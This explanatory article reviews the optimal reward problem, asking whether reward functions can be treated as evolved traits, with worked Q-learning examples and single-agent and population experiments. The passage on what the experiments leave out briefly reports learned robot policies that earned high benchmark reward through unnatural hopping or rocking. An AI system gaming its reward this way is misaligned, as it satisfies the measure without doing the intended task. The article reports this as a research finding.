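# Can reward functions be treated as evolved adaptive traits? What single-agent work showed and what populations add

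## Fitness, reward and learning within a lifetime

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives at each moment from a rule called the reward function, which an engineer usually writes. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) cites the program that mastered the board game Go, whose reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end. Other reward functions took more work. Sony's engineers rewarded their racing program for progress around the track, and it learned to trail a fast opponent and collect that reward without risking a collision, so they added a separate reward for overtaking.

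No engineer designs an animal's reward function. Many of an animal's likes and dislikes are present from birth, and the usual explanation is that natural selection favored ancestors that had them. This suggests treating a reward function as a trait like beak shape or coat color, which varies between individuals, passes from parent to child, and spreads or disappears depending on how well its carriers survive and reproduce. The idea is easy to try in simulation, because a simulated animal's reward function can be as simple as two numbers that anyone can read and change.

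### A forager and what it learns

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, built such an animal, a disc on a flat, walled field. Its sensors cover a 120-degree arc in front of it. It moves by pushing with its left and right sides, and it eats a piece of food by touching it with its front, which adds one unit of energy. It uses energy both to move and to stay alive, so it has to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 time steps to maintain its energy level.

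The forager, or more strictly the part of it that learns and decides, is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the food, the walls and the other animals are, how fast the forager is moving, how much energy it has left. (The sensors pick up only part of this.) An *action* is a choice of how hard to push on each side. The *policy* is the rule that leads from what the agent senses to what it does, and it is the thing that learning changes. The *reward function* turns what happens into a number, which in this simulation is

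reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force used).

The two weights differ between foragers. A forager with a positive w_food and a slightly negative w_act is rewarded for eating and penalized for effort. A forager with both signs reversed will use the same learning algorithm but learn to avoid food and waste energy. The algorithm does not depend on where the reward comes from or whether it benefits the animal.

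The agent learns to increase the sum of its future rewards, *discounted* so that later ones count for less. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kanagawa and Doya set γ to 0.999, so a meal 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight. At 0.99 it would keep less than 1%, and a forager would have little reason to learn to make the trip.

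A *value function* estimates this discounted sum for each state. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight". For example, a bare patch of ground gives no reward itself but has a high value if it is next to food. The related *action-value function*, written Q(s, a) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the discounted sum expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

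Kanagawa and Doya's foragers learn with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which adjusts a neural network that serves as the policy. An older method, Q-learning, is easier to follow, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used it for a simpler forager that lives on a grid of six by six squares. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects the entry for what it has just done:

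Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)].

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the agent's next state, and the last term uses the highest entry for that state. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves toward this estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.99, every entry starts at zero, and eating gives a reward of 1. The first meal raises the entry for "eat, on the food square" to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. The next time the forager steps onto that square from a neighboring one, it receives no reward, but the highest entry for the food square is 0.19, so the entry for taking that step rises to about 0.019. Over many trips, the values come to increase along the path to the food, which guides the forager there from squares where it has never eaten.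 The forager usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally acts at random, since otherwise it might never find a second food site.

Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward function the agent has, given unlimited experience and a suitably shrinking learning rate. But a forager with a short life may die long before it learns that policy.

### Built-in reward and learned reward

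The reward for eating is *primary reward*. It works from the first day, and in animals evolution has built it in. The value that the neighboring square acquired is *secondary reward*, a learned prediction of primary reward that guides behavior as if it were a reward itself. Secondary reward depends on the animal's history, so a forager born on the other side of the field would attach it to other places.

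Exploration can be a primary reward, one that an animal does not have to learn by association, just as food, water, sex and escape from pain are. The psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory held roughly that only such obvious needs are primary and that animals learn to value everything else by association. Singh and colleagues recount why most psychologists gave up that theory as an account of curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, and will cross electrified grids to do it. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with being fed. More directly, a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward it predicts keeps turning up, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating animals without any such renewal. A reward can therefore be built in and still have only a distant connection with survival,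 so selection can act on far more rewards than those for bodily needs.

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show reward arriving from the environment, which is misleading for animals. When an animal eats a berry, it learns from a signal that its own nervous system produces, and the same berry yields a weaker signal once the animal is full. Singh and colleagues therefore distinguish the external environment, which holds the berry, from an internal environment, which consists of the parts of the animal's body that lie outside its learning system. All reward signals, including those for food, arise in the internal environment. This matters for the evolutionary question because offspring can inherit a rule for generating reward that belongs to the animal's body, but could not inherit a reward that the outside world supplied.

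### Two loops

A forager in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation inherits its two reward weights from its single parent, each with a small random change, and keeps them for life. It does not inherit what the parent learned, so its policy network starts out random and it has to learn for itself how to steer toward food. How well it learns depends partly on its reward weights. A well-fed forager is more likely to produce a child at any given step, and a starving or old one is more likely to die.

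Learning within one life is the *inner loop*, and the slower process that changes which reward functions exist from one life to the next is the *outer loop*. As Mathewson describes it, the agent cannot rewrite its own reward function while it lives. *Fitness* determines which reward functions persist in the outer loop. It is measured over a whole lifetime, and the agent need never receive it as a signal. Fitness is not discounted, so a meal late in life can count as much as an early one, even though the learner, looking ahead, gives the later meal less weight.

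One option is to reward the agent for exactly the events that count as fitness. If fitness is the number of children, this *fitness-based reward* is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. However, a different reward function may lead the same learner to higher fitness. The optimal reward problem is the search for the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the two loops also capture different information, with the reward function coming to hold what stays the same across all the environments in which agents live and the value function holding what is particular to one. For example, food is worth having in every field, but its location varies, so each animal must learn where to find it.

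This separation may not be strict. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point to theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete inside a single brain. They suggest that such patterns could encode reward functions, in which case something like the outer loop might run within one lifetime. The proposal is conceptual, and the simulated foragers do not work this way.

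### Natural selection and adaptation

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs, so long legs spread. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) reviews many authors' attempts to reduce this process to a short list of conditions and arrives at three: the members of a population vary in some characteristic, the variation causes them to reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit it.

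The word "causes" excludes weights that spread by chance or by hitchhiking. A forager with an unremarkable reward function may have many children because it was born beside a pile of food, and its weights then become more common by accident. Or a forager may inherit two mutations, one that raises w_food and one that slightly changes w_act. If the first makes its descendants eat better and the second makes no difference, both still spread because they are inherited together. Someone who tracked only the average weights would see w_act change over generations and might well attribute the change to selection on w_act.

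The word "rates" matters too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that each split into two offspring, type A after one day and type B after two. Counting offspring per lifetime shows no difference between them, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only the square root of 2. After ten days, a single A has become 1,024 and a single B has become 32. A reward function that makes its carriers breed earlier can spread without increasing the number of offspring per lifetime, and an experimenter who scores only lifetime totals will miss this advantage.

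The three conditions describe a process, while calling a trait an *adaptation* here is a claim about how that trait came to exist. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, distinguish "adaptation" from "adaptive". A trait is adaptive if it helps its bearer now. It is an adaptation if it exists because selection favored it in the past, whether or not it still helps. They give the human appendix as an example of an adaptation that is no longer adaptive. A trait that arose by luck may also be adaptive without being an adaptation.

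Biologists also disagree about how much selection must have shaped a trait before it counts as an adaptation. Lloyd, in *Adaptation*, contrasts the peppered moths of industrial England with woodpeckers. Birds ate the pale moths that stood out on sooty trees, and the dark form took over, but this replaced one existing form with another without producing a new mechanism. The woodpecker's chisel beak, cushioned skull and very long tongue are complex equipment that selection built up step by step. Lloyd reserves "adaptation" for cases like the woodpecker, while acknowledging a broader sense that covers any product of selection. A pair of inherited weights can hardly meet the stricter standard, because it has so little structure for selection to build. It can meet the broader one if the weights are common because of what they led earlier carriers to do. Showing that the weights are useful is not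 enough to establish this. The biologist George Williams called adaptation an "onerous concept" because the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts it.

### What "evolved" can mean

Researchers use the word "evolved" for reward functions that came about in quite different ways, and the differences affect which of these claims they can make.

One difference between the single-agent and population studies is how they select reward functions. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a program runs an agent through sampled environments, counts the food it eats in each lifetime, and averages the counts into a central score. Kanagawa and Doya compute no such score. Their foragers eat, breed and die by local rules, and a reward function spreads if its carriers leave descendants. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, by Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, did something similar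 with a small number of robots. Each robot hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns using its body, with no explicit communication of fitness between them. Central scoring lets the experimenter define success, but the process can still be selection. Godfrey-Smith notes that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and a breeder who ranks dogs is still selecting among inherited variants.

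Inheritance is a separate matter, and it is where the word "evolutionary" misleads most. Singh and colleagues call their perspective evolutionary, but they found their reward functions by testing 54,000 combinations of values on a grid, and no candidate was the parent of another. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier paper by the same group, makes clear that this was deliberate, because the framework defines what a good reward function is without committing to a way of finding one. A reward function found this way may be excellent for its agent, but it cannot be an adaptation, because it had no earlier carriers whose reproduction could explain its presence. Central scoring and inheritance can also go together, as in most of evolutionary robotics, where a program ranks the candidates and breeds from the best.

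The fitness of a reward function can also depend on the other agents in the population. The grid forager lives alone, so a given reward function has the same expected fitness every time it is tested. On Kanagawa and Doya's field, the foragers eat from a common supply, and a birth succeeds only if there is free space near the parent. A reward weight that helps an agent among poor foragers may hurt it once its neighbors forage just as well. The later *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) adds predators with inherited reward weights of their own. The prey have a weight for the sight of a predator, which works as fear when it is negative. How useful that fear is depends on how well the predators hunt, which in turn depends on rewards that are evolving at the same time. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general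 point that when every agent is learning, the reward function that best serves fitness keeps changing, and evolution has no clear fixed point.

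## The optimal reward problem and its first experiments

A lone forager is the simplest case to study because no other animal can change how well its reward function serves it. Singh and colleagues first defined the optimal reward problem for such foragers in 2009 and generalized the definition a year later.

### The definition

The 2010 version is

r\*_A = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), E⟩} [F(h)].

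The formula is easiest to read from the right. A history, h, is the record of what an agent observed and did from its first step to its last. The fitness function F assigns each history a number, such as the count of meals. The expression ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for agent A acting in environment E while it learns from reward function r. Moves can fail and the agent sometimes acts at random, so the same agent in the same environment can produce many different histories, and the inner 𝔼 averages fitness over them. The outer 𝔼 averages over environments, which occur with probabilities given by P. R_A is the set of permitted reward functions, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average fitness, which is the optimal reward function, r\*_A.

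The subscript A covers everything about the learner, including its algorithm, its memory and the values it starts with, and a different learner may have a different optimal reward. The 2009 definition let the reward depend only on the agent's current state, while the 2010 definition lets it depend on the whole history, which also allows a reward for doing something the agent has not done lately.

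Singh and colleagues estimated this average for each candidate reward function by trying several combinations of learning rate and rate of random action and keeping the best score. This made a reward function unlikely to lose just because the learner was badly tuned.

Sorg (2011) restated the definition for engineers in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. The designer has one reward function, which measures how well the agent does, and gives the agent another to learn from. Sorg also dropped the distribution over environments, since a single environment that begins with a random choice can represent several.

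### Why the optimum never does worse

The definition requires R_A to contain the fitness-based reward function, r_F. Write J(r) for the average fitness of an agent that learns from r. Then

J(r\*_A) = max J(r) ≥ J(r_F),

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member. The tallest person in a room is at least as tall as everyone else in it. So the optimal reward function never does worse than the fitness-based one, and no experiment was needed to establish this. If nothing beats r_F, then r_F is itself optimal. Experiments can show whether something does beat it, by how much, and what the winner rewards.

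As Sorg points out, the guarantee holds even when the agent discounts future reward and the fitness measure does not. But it covers only the true optimum, while a search finds the candidate that scored highest in a limited number of trials. In Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the best candidate from a search using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 when retested with fresh random seeds. The other two finalists from that search also scored lower on retesting. Metoyer suggests a "winner's curse", in which the highest of many noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky as well as good. All three finalists from the paper's other search, which was purely random, scored higher on retesting, so the effect is not inevitable.

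### Hungry-Thirsty

Singh and colleagues' first world is a six-by-six grid, which walls divide into four rooms with gaps between them. One corner has food and another has water. These corners change between lives but not within a life. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on each later step, so after about ten steps on average.

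Fitness goes up by one for each step the agent is not hungry, over a life of 75,000 steps. Water adds nothing to fitness directly.

The reward function depends only on hunger and thirst. It therefore consists of four numbers, one for each combination, and the search tried 3,240 sets of values between −1 and 1. Some of these were fitness-based, with one reward, c, for every step on which the agent is not hungry and a lower reward, d, for every other step. If the agent is not hungry for F of its T steps, its total reward is

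cF + d(T − F) = (c − d)F + dT.

Since T is the same for every agent, more total reward means more fitness, whatever the value of d. When d is zero, the paper calls the function *simple fitness-based*.

The best simple fitness-based function did very poorly. The best fitness-based function did better, and many of the remaining functions did better still. The overall winner had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
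|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The 1.0 oddly rewards thirst, but it rarely applies. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it can be thirsty and not hungry only when thirst returns right after a meal, which happens about one time in ten. The top row matters more because the agent is hungry most of the time. In that row, the winning reward function gives the agent 0.04 less reward per step when it is thirsty than when it isn't.

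Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty, and plotted the highest fitness any reward function achieved at each penalty. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far longer than the best one did, but their agents ate too little because drinking was so rewarding.

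Agents with the winning reward function learned to go back and forth between food and water. The function penalized thirst, which is bad in all of these worlds, and the agents learned for themselves where the water was.

People find it hard to strike this balance by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a version of Hungry-Thirsty, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. One participant reasoned that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink forever. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the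 same task to test an aid for choosing between reward functions.

### How a small penalty produces exploration

Changing d does not change which behavior is best, but a slightly negative d helps a lot because of the agent's starting values.

Every entry in the agent's table starts within 0.001 of zero. Suppose hunger gives a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first time the agent tries an action that leaves it hungry, the entry for that action falls to about −0.005. The untried actions in the same state now have higher entries, so the agent picks one of them on its next visit. It therefore tries the actions in one square after another, although nobody programmed it to explore.

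The starting values are *optimistic*, meaning higher than the true ones. An agent that stayed hungry forever at −0.05 a step would have a true value of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5 in every state, but its table starts at about zero. With a simple fitness-based reward function, an action that achieves nothing keeps an entry near zero, so the agent has little reason to try anything else and depends mostly on its occasional random actions to find food.

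*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports a similar effect in other small worlds, where Q-learning was faster with a penalty for each step than with a reward for reaching the goal. However, artint.info's *Learning to Act* explains that an optimistic agent can go on overrating a state for a long time, because the state looks bad only once all of its actions do.

This kind of exploration does not depend on rewarding anything in particular. Sorg notes that adding a constant c to every reward shifts all values by c/(1 − γ), so an engineer could leave out a uniform penalty of 0.05, start every entry at 5 instead of zero, and get the same behavior. Shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged, are likewise equivalent to a change in starting values. The best fitness-based function can also make starting values optimistic, so it is a fairer comparison than the simple one. The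 winning function improves on the best fitness-based one mainly by treating thirst differently from other hungry states.

### A different learner, a different best reward

The thirst penalty may not be useful to every learner. Booth and colleagues divided experience in their version of Hungry-Thirsty into episodes of 200 steps and tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning. With the original discount factor of 0.99, the best function was fitness-based, giving −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, regardless of thirst. These agents trained for 400,000 steps in total, more than five times the original lifetime, which may have given them time to learn the value of water without a thirst penalty.

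Changing the discount factor to 0.8 produced a ranking of reward functions almost unrelated to the original one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Booth and colleagues also tested other learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by their participants. For proximal policy optimization and a related method called A2C, the best was the simple fitness-based kind that had done so badly in 2009, which gave a reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise.

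This is consistent with the definition, which ties the optimal reward to a particular agent. But because part of an optimal reward function may reflect how an animal learns, it is risky to treat the function as a list of what is good for the animal in a given world.

The best reward function also depends on how long the agent lives. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish is worth 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. A Q-learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewards eating worms and strongly penalizes eating fish, which reverses the designer's preferences. An agent that learned to fish would have too little time left to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best function rewards eating fish and penalizes eating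 worms. Agents that learned from the designer's reward, with the best constant added, turned to fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

### Boxes

The second world appears in both original papers, and Singh and colleagues report the fullest results. It uses the same kind of grid, but two of the four corners each hold a box. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. Then the box is fully open and the food has escaped. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

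The reward function depends on whether the agent is hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where the agent is. Seven combinations of hunger and box state can occur, and the search tried 54,000 sets of reward values for them under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the *step* condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000.

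The winners in each condition were as follows.

| State of agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
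| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function beat the best fitness-based one. It also rewarded being hungry with a half-open box more than any other hungry state, so the agent was rewarded for opening boxes whether or not it got a meal.

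This helps most in the step condition. During the foodless first half, an agent with the fitness-based function receives −0.01 on every step. Opening a box is no better than walking into a wall, so the agent has no reason to learn the way to the boxes. Its initial optimism has probably largely worn off by the time food appears. An agent with the best function receives −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise, and from this difference it learns where the boxes are and how to open them. When food arrives at step 10,000, it only has to learn to eat. Its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate from then on, whereas the fitness-based agent's rises slowly at first and faster as it learns.

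Singh and colleagues describe the early box-opening as play and the step condition as an extreme version of childhood, when an animal can practice before its behavior counts for fitness. They also write that the step condition shows especially clearly that the best reward functions give "positive primary reward" to activities without a direct link to fitness, but the reward for a half-open box is positive only in the constant condition. In the step condition it is less negative than the alternatives, which is enough because the learner needs only a relative advantage.

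The best functions also give more reward for eating while the other box is open (0.7 or 0.5) than while it is closed (0.3). Agents with these functions learned to run back and forth between the boxes, while those with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Running is the better strategy because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer. Here too, some functions went too far, and their agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but were too busy to eat.

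### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Psychologists call behavior extrinsically motivated when an animal does it for a specific outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated when the animal does it for its own sake, as in play. Researchers who build curious machines often add an intrinsic reward to the reward for the task. The Boxes search did not separate the two kinds of reward. It produced rewards for both eating and opening boxes because both raised fitness.

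Singh and colleagues conclude from this that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in degree. A reward is more extrinsic, and less intrinsic, the more directly and reliably the rewarded behavior leads to reproductive success. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. By a strict standard, every primary reward would count as intrinsic, since none is given for reproductive success itself.

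Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most rewards depend on what happens both inside and outside the animal, so dependence on internal state is not enough to make a reward intrinsic. Food is less rewarding to a full animal, for instance, and a reward for curiosity might depend on both an event and how well the animal can predict it. In the 2010 paper's other experiment, a worm-hunting agent did best with a large reward for actions it had not taken recently, which requires a memory of its own past. The paper uses this result to explain why intrinsic rewards often involve internal states, but does not define them that way.

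The line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is blurred. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, yet neither drinking nor opening a box adds anything to fitness, and both are steps toward a meal. Thirst seems extrinsic mainly because it is a familiar bodily need.

The experiments support part of this conclusion by showing that one selection process can produce rewards at different distances from fitness. The claim that there is no sharper distinction rests more on the framework, which classifies rewards only by their relation to fitness. A psychologist might instead distinguish the two by how they feel or by which brain circuits produce them, and the seven numbers in the table provide no evidence for or against that distinction.

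### What the experiments leave out

The search could find only reward functions that its features could express. Singh and colleagues included the state of the boxes so that a reward function could encourage playing with them. The search found that opening boxes was worth rewarding and how large the reward should be, but the experimenters had already picked out boxes as a candidate. They also chose which values to test after trying various reward functions in the same environments, and they set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile. Barto and colleagues say that they were looking for reward functions with an advantage over others, not necessarily the best one.

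The reward functions also did not inherit their values from one another. An exhaustive search will find a narrow fitness peak wherever it lies, but a lineage that changes by small mutations has to pass through intermediate values and may fail if those do worse. The plot of thirst penalties, where fitness rises toward 0.04, does not establish that such a path exists. Each point is the best result for that penalty with the other reward values free to vary, so neighboring points may belong to very different reward functions. The experiments therefore do not show whether evolution could have found either winner.

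Each agent is also alone in its environment, and its food never runs out, so the optimal reward function does not change during the search.

Finally, the experimenters chose the measure of fitness, and a reward function is optimal only for that measure. A meal is hard to fake in these small worlds, but in richer ones an agent can score well without behaving as intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a simulated robot learns from it, and the model revises it based on the results. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of the learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the paper's authors rated them and judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backward or rocked in place scored about as well.

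Singh and colleagues treat eating as a surrogate for reproductive success and remark that they could as well have called it procreation. The mathematics would be the same. But in these worlds, agents live equally long however much they eat, and none leave offspring.

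## Why a limited learner can gain from a reward that differs from fitness

The Q-learners in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes could have learned the fittest behavior from a simple fitness-based reward if they had had unlimited time. Their lives were too short for that, and the winning reward functions helped them make better use of the time they had. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made the general claim that a reward that differs from fitness can help a *bounded* agent, and that the kind of limit determines which reward helps. A bounded agent is one limited in lifetime, memory, perception, planning depth or learning method. Their paper is about engineers, but in nature evolution takes the engineer's place and fitness replaces the engineer's goal.

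It isn't obvious why a limited learner would gain from a reward that differs from fitness, because an agent that is bad at maximizing fitness will probably be bad at maximizing other things too.

### Six types of agent

An agent has settings besides its reward function, such as its learning rate, planning depth and form of memory. Sorg and colleagues compare three ways of choosing these settings: keeping the usual ones, finding the best that the available computer can run, or imagining the best with no limits. Combining these with two ways of choosing the reward gives six types of agent.

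| | Usual settings | Best settings within limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward | D | E | F |

A step to the right or down the table only adds options, so it cannot lower the best achievable fitness. Therefore A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. These inequalities don't determine which steps raise the best achievable fitness.

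Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B in many environments. In other words, a different reward still helps after the engineer has tuned everything else as well as the limits allow. They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward, so that C and F do equally well. (The paper prints this as a comparison of E and F, but the reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg states it that way in his thesis.)

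The conjecture about unbounded agents is nearly true by definition. An agent with no limits could use any possible rule for choosing actions based on past experience. One of those rules leads to the highest fitness, and no reward can improve an agent that already follows it. "Unbounded" therefore means much more than having a fast computer. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that all reinforcement learning agents are bounded in practice. The conjecture also applies to an agent whose reward affects only its own behavior, and other learners can change the result.

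Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D, keeping the settings fixed and changing only the reward. This leaves open whether better settings would have removed the need for a different reward, although the first experiment addresses this by varying one important setting.

### Planning a route to a worm

The agent in this experiment is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor, and the bird can cross between rows only at the left edge. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two. Fitness is the long-run average number of worms eaten per step, which Sorg and colleagues estimated from runs of 200,000 steps.

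The bird does not use Q-learning. It counts how often each action has led from one state to another, uses the frequencies as a model of its world, and plans with that model. At planning depth d, the value of an action is

Q_d(s, a) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + γ max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b)], with Q_0 = 0.

Here T̂(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of times that action a in state s has led to state s′. The bird takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

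The bird can see the worm but cannot always plan a way to reach it. A bird at the end of the top corridor needs six moves to reach a worm at the end of the bottom one, a step to eat it, and one more step to receive the reward. A planner of depth 8 can find this plan, but at depth 3 every plan from that square has a value of zero, so the bird wanders at random until it happens to come closer.

Sorg and colleagues considered rewards of the form

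reward = β_E × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago, 0.5 for one it took two steps ago, and 0.99 for one it took 100 steps ago. A positive β_c therefore rewards the bird for doing what it has not done lately. Setting β_E to 1 and β_c to 0 gives the fitness-based reward.

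They searched for the best weights separately at every planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird does not plan at all, so no reward can change its behavior. At depth 8 and above, the fitness-based reward already produces the best behavior. At depths 1 to 7, the best reward led to higher fitness than the fitness-based reward because it made the bird search the grid systematically when the worm was too far away to plan a route to it. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did as well as, or better than, a bird with the fitness-based reward and two more steps of planning.

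This pattern fits the conjecture about unbounded agents. It also shows that a limited agent gains from a reward that differs from fitness only if it has enough ability to act on that reward.

### Searching for a worm it cannot see

The second experiment removed the limit on planning depth but hid the worm unless the bird was on the same square. The bird knew its location and whether it was hungry, but it did not remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal.

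This makes its model misleading. Suppose the bird eats its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm is in one of the other corridors, and none will appear in the top one until the bird has eaten elsewhere. But the model records only that the top corridor has sometimes held food, so the bird goes back there. Each failure lowers the model's estimate of the chance of food there without bringing it to zero. If the bird has never found food anywhere else, the top corridor still looks like the best choice, and the bird keeps returning to it.

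Singh and colleagues ran the same agent in the same world for lives of 10,000 steps and counted the worms for each of the two versions.

| Agent | Worms per step over 200,000 steps | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | 0.0000086 | 1.1 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 60.5 |
| Best reward | 0.0745 | 408.7 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | – |

In the longer runs, a bird that acted at random ate about 700 times as often as one that planned perfectly with the fitness-based reward but had a bad model.

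The two columns measure fitness over different horizons, so scaling up one does not give the other. With the fitness-based reward, the bird's rate of 0.0000086 amounts to only 1.7 worms in 200,000 steps. It eats about one worm in its first 10,000 steps and hardly any after that, so a longer run mainly adds steps without food and lowers the average. The random bird's rate is the same in both versions. The rate for the best reward is higher in the longer runs, perhaps because a slow start lowers the average less.

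The best weights were 0.147 for being satiated and 0.989 for actions the bird had not taken recently. Only their ratio matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the bird's decisions unchanged. The bird's fitness depends only on worms, but the weight on actions not taken recently has to be larger because it must outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby.

The unbounded agent in the table keeps track of which corridors it has already checked. The best reward achieves some of the same effect without this memory by making the bird leave places it has just visited. With this reward, the bird reached about 65% of the unbounded agent's rate. Learners usually explore early and then stop, but this bird has to keep exploring for its whole life.

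### Avoiding what the model gets wrong

Agents with other limits can need other rewards, including some that discourage exploring certain places. In another world built by Sorg and colleagues, a dark room covers two squares that the bird cannot tell apart. The bird's model predicts that it will sometimes enter on one side and come out on the other, so with the fitness-based reward the bird keeps going in and coming out on the same side.

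The best reward in this world heavily penalized situations where the model's recent predictions had been wrong, with a weight of −0.963. It also rewarded being satiated, with a weight of 0.267. A small weight of 0.047 rewarded actions the bird had rarely tried, because a new bird's model is wrong everywhere and the bird must explore to improve it. Birds with this reward detoured around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for birds with the fitness-based reward. An unbounded agent would probably walk straight through the room, so the best reward for a limited agent can lead to behavior that would be a mistake for a more capable one.

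The same weights also worked in a world where a giant fan blows the bird away from the worm. With them, the bird got 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 using weights tuned to that world and 0.0335 using the fitness-based reward. This is modest evidence that a reward matched to an agent's limitation can be useful in more than one environment, as an inherited reward would need to be.

Sorg and colleagues designed these worlds to expose particular limits and chose reward features they expected to help. The experiments therefore show that a reward can make up for a limit, but not how often this happens. Their final experiment used a standard problem called Acrobot, in which an arm with two joints has to swing its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step until the arm succeeds. With a reward of about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, the agent succeeded faster at every level of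 detail they tried for its value function except the coarsest.

### Shaping rewards

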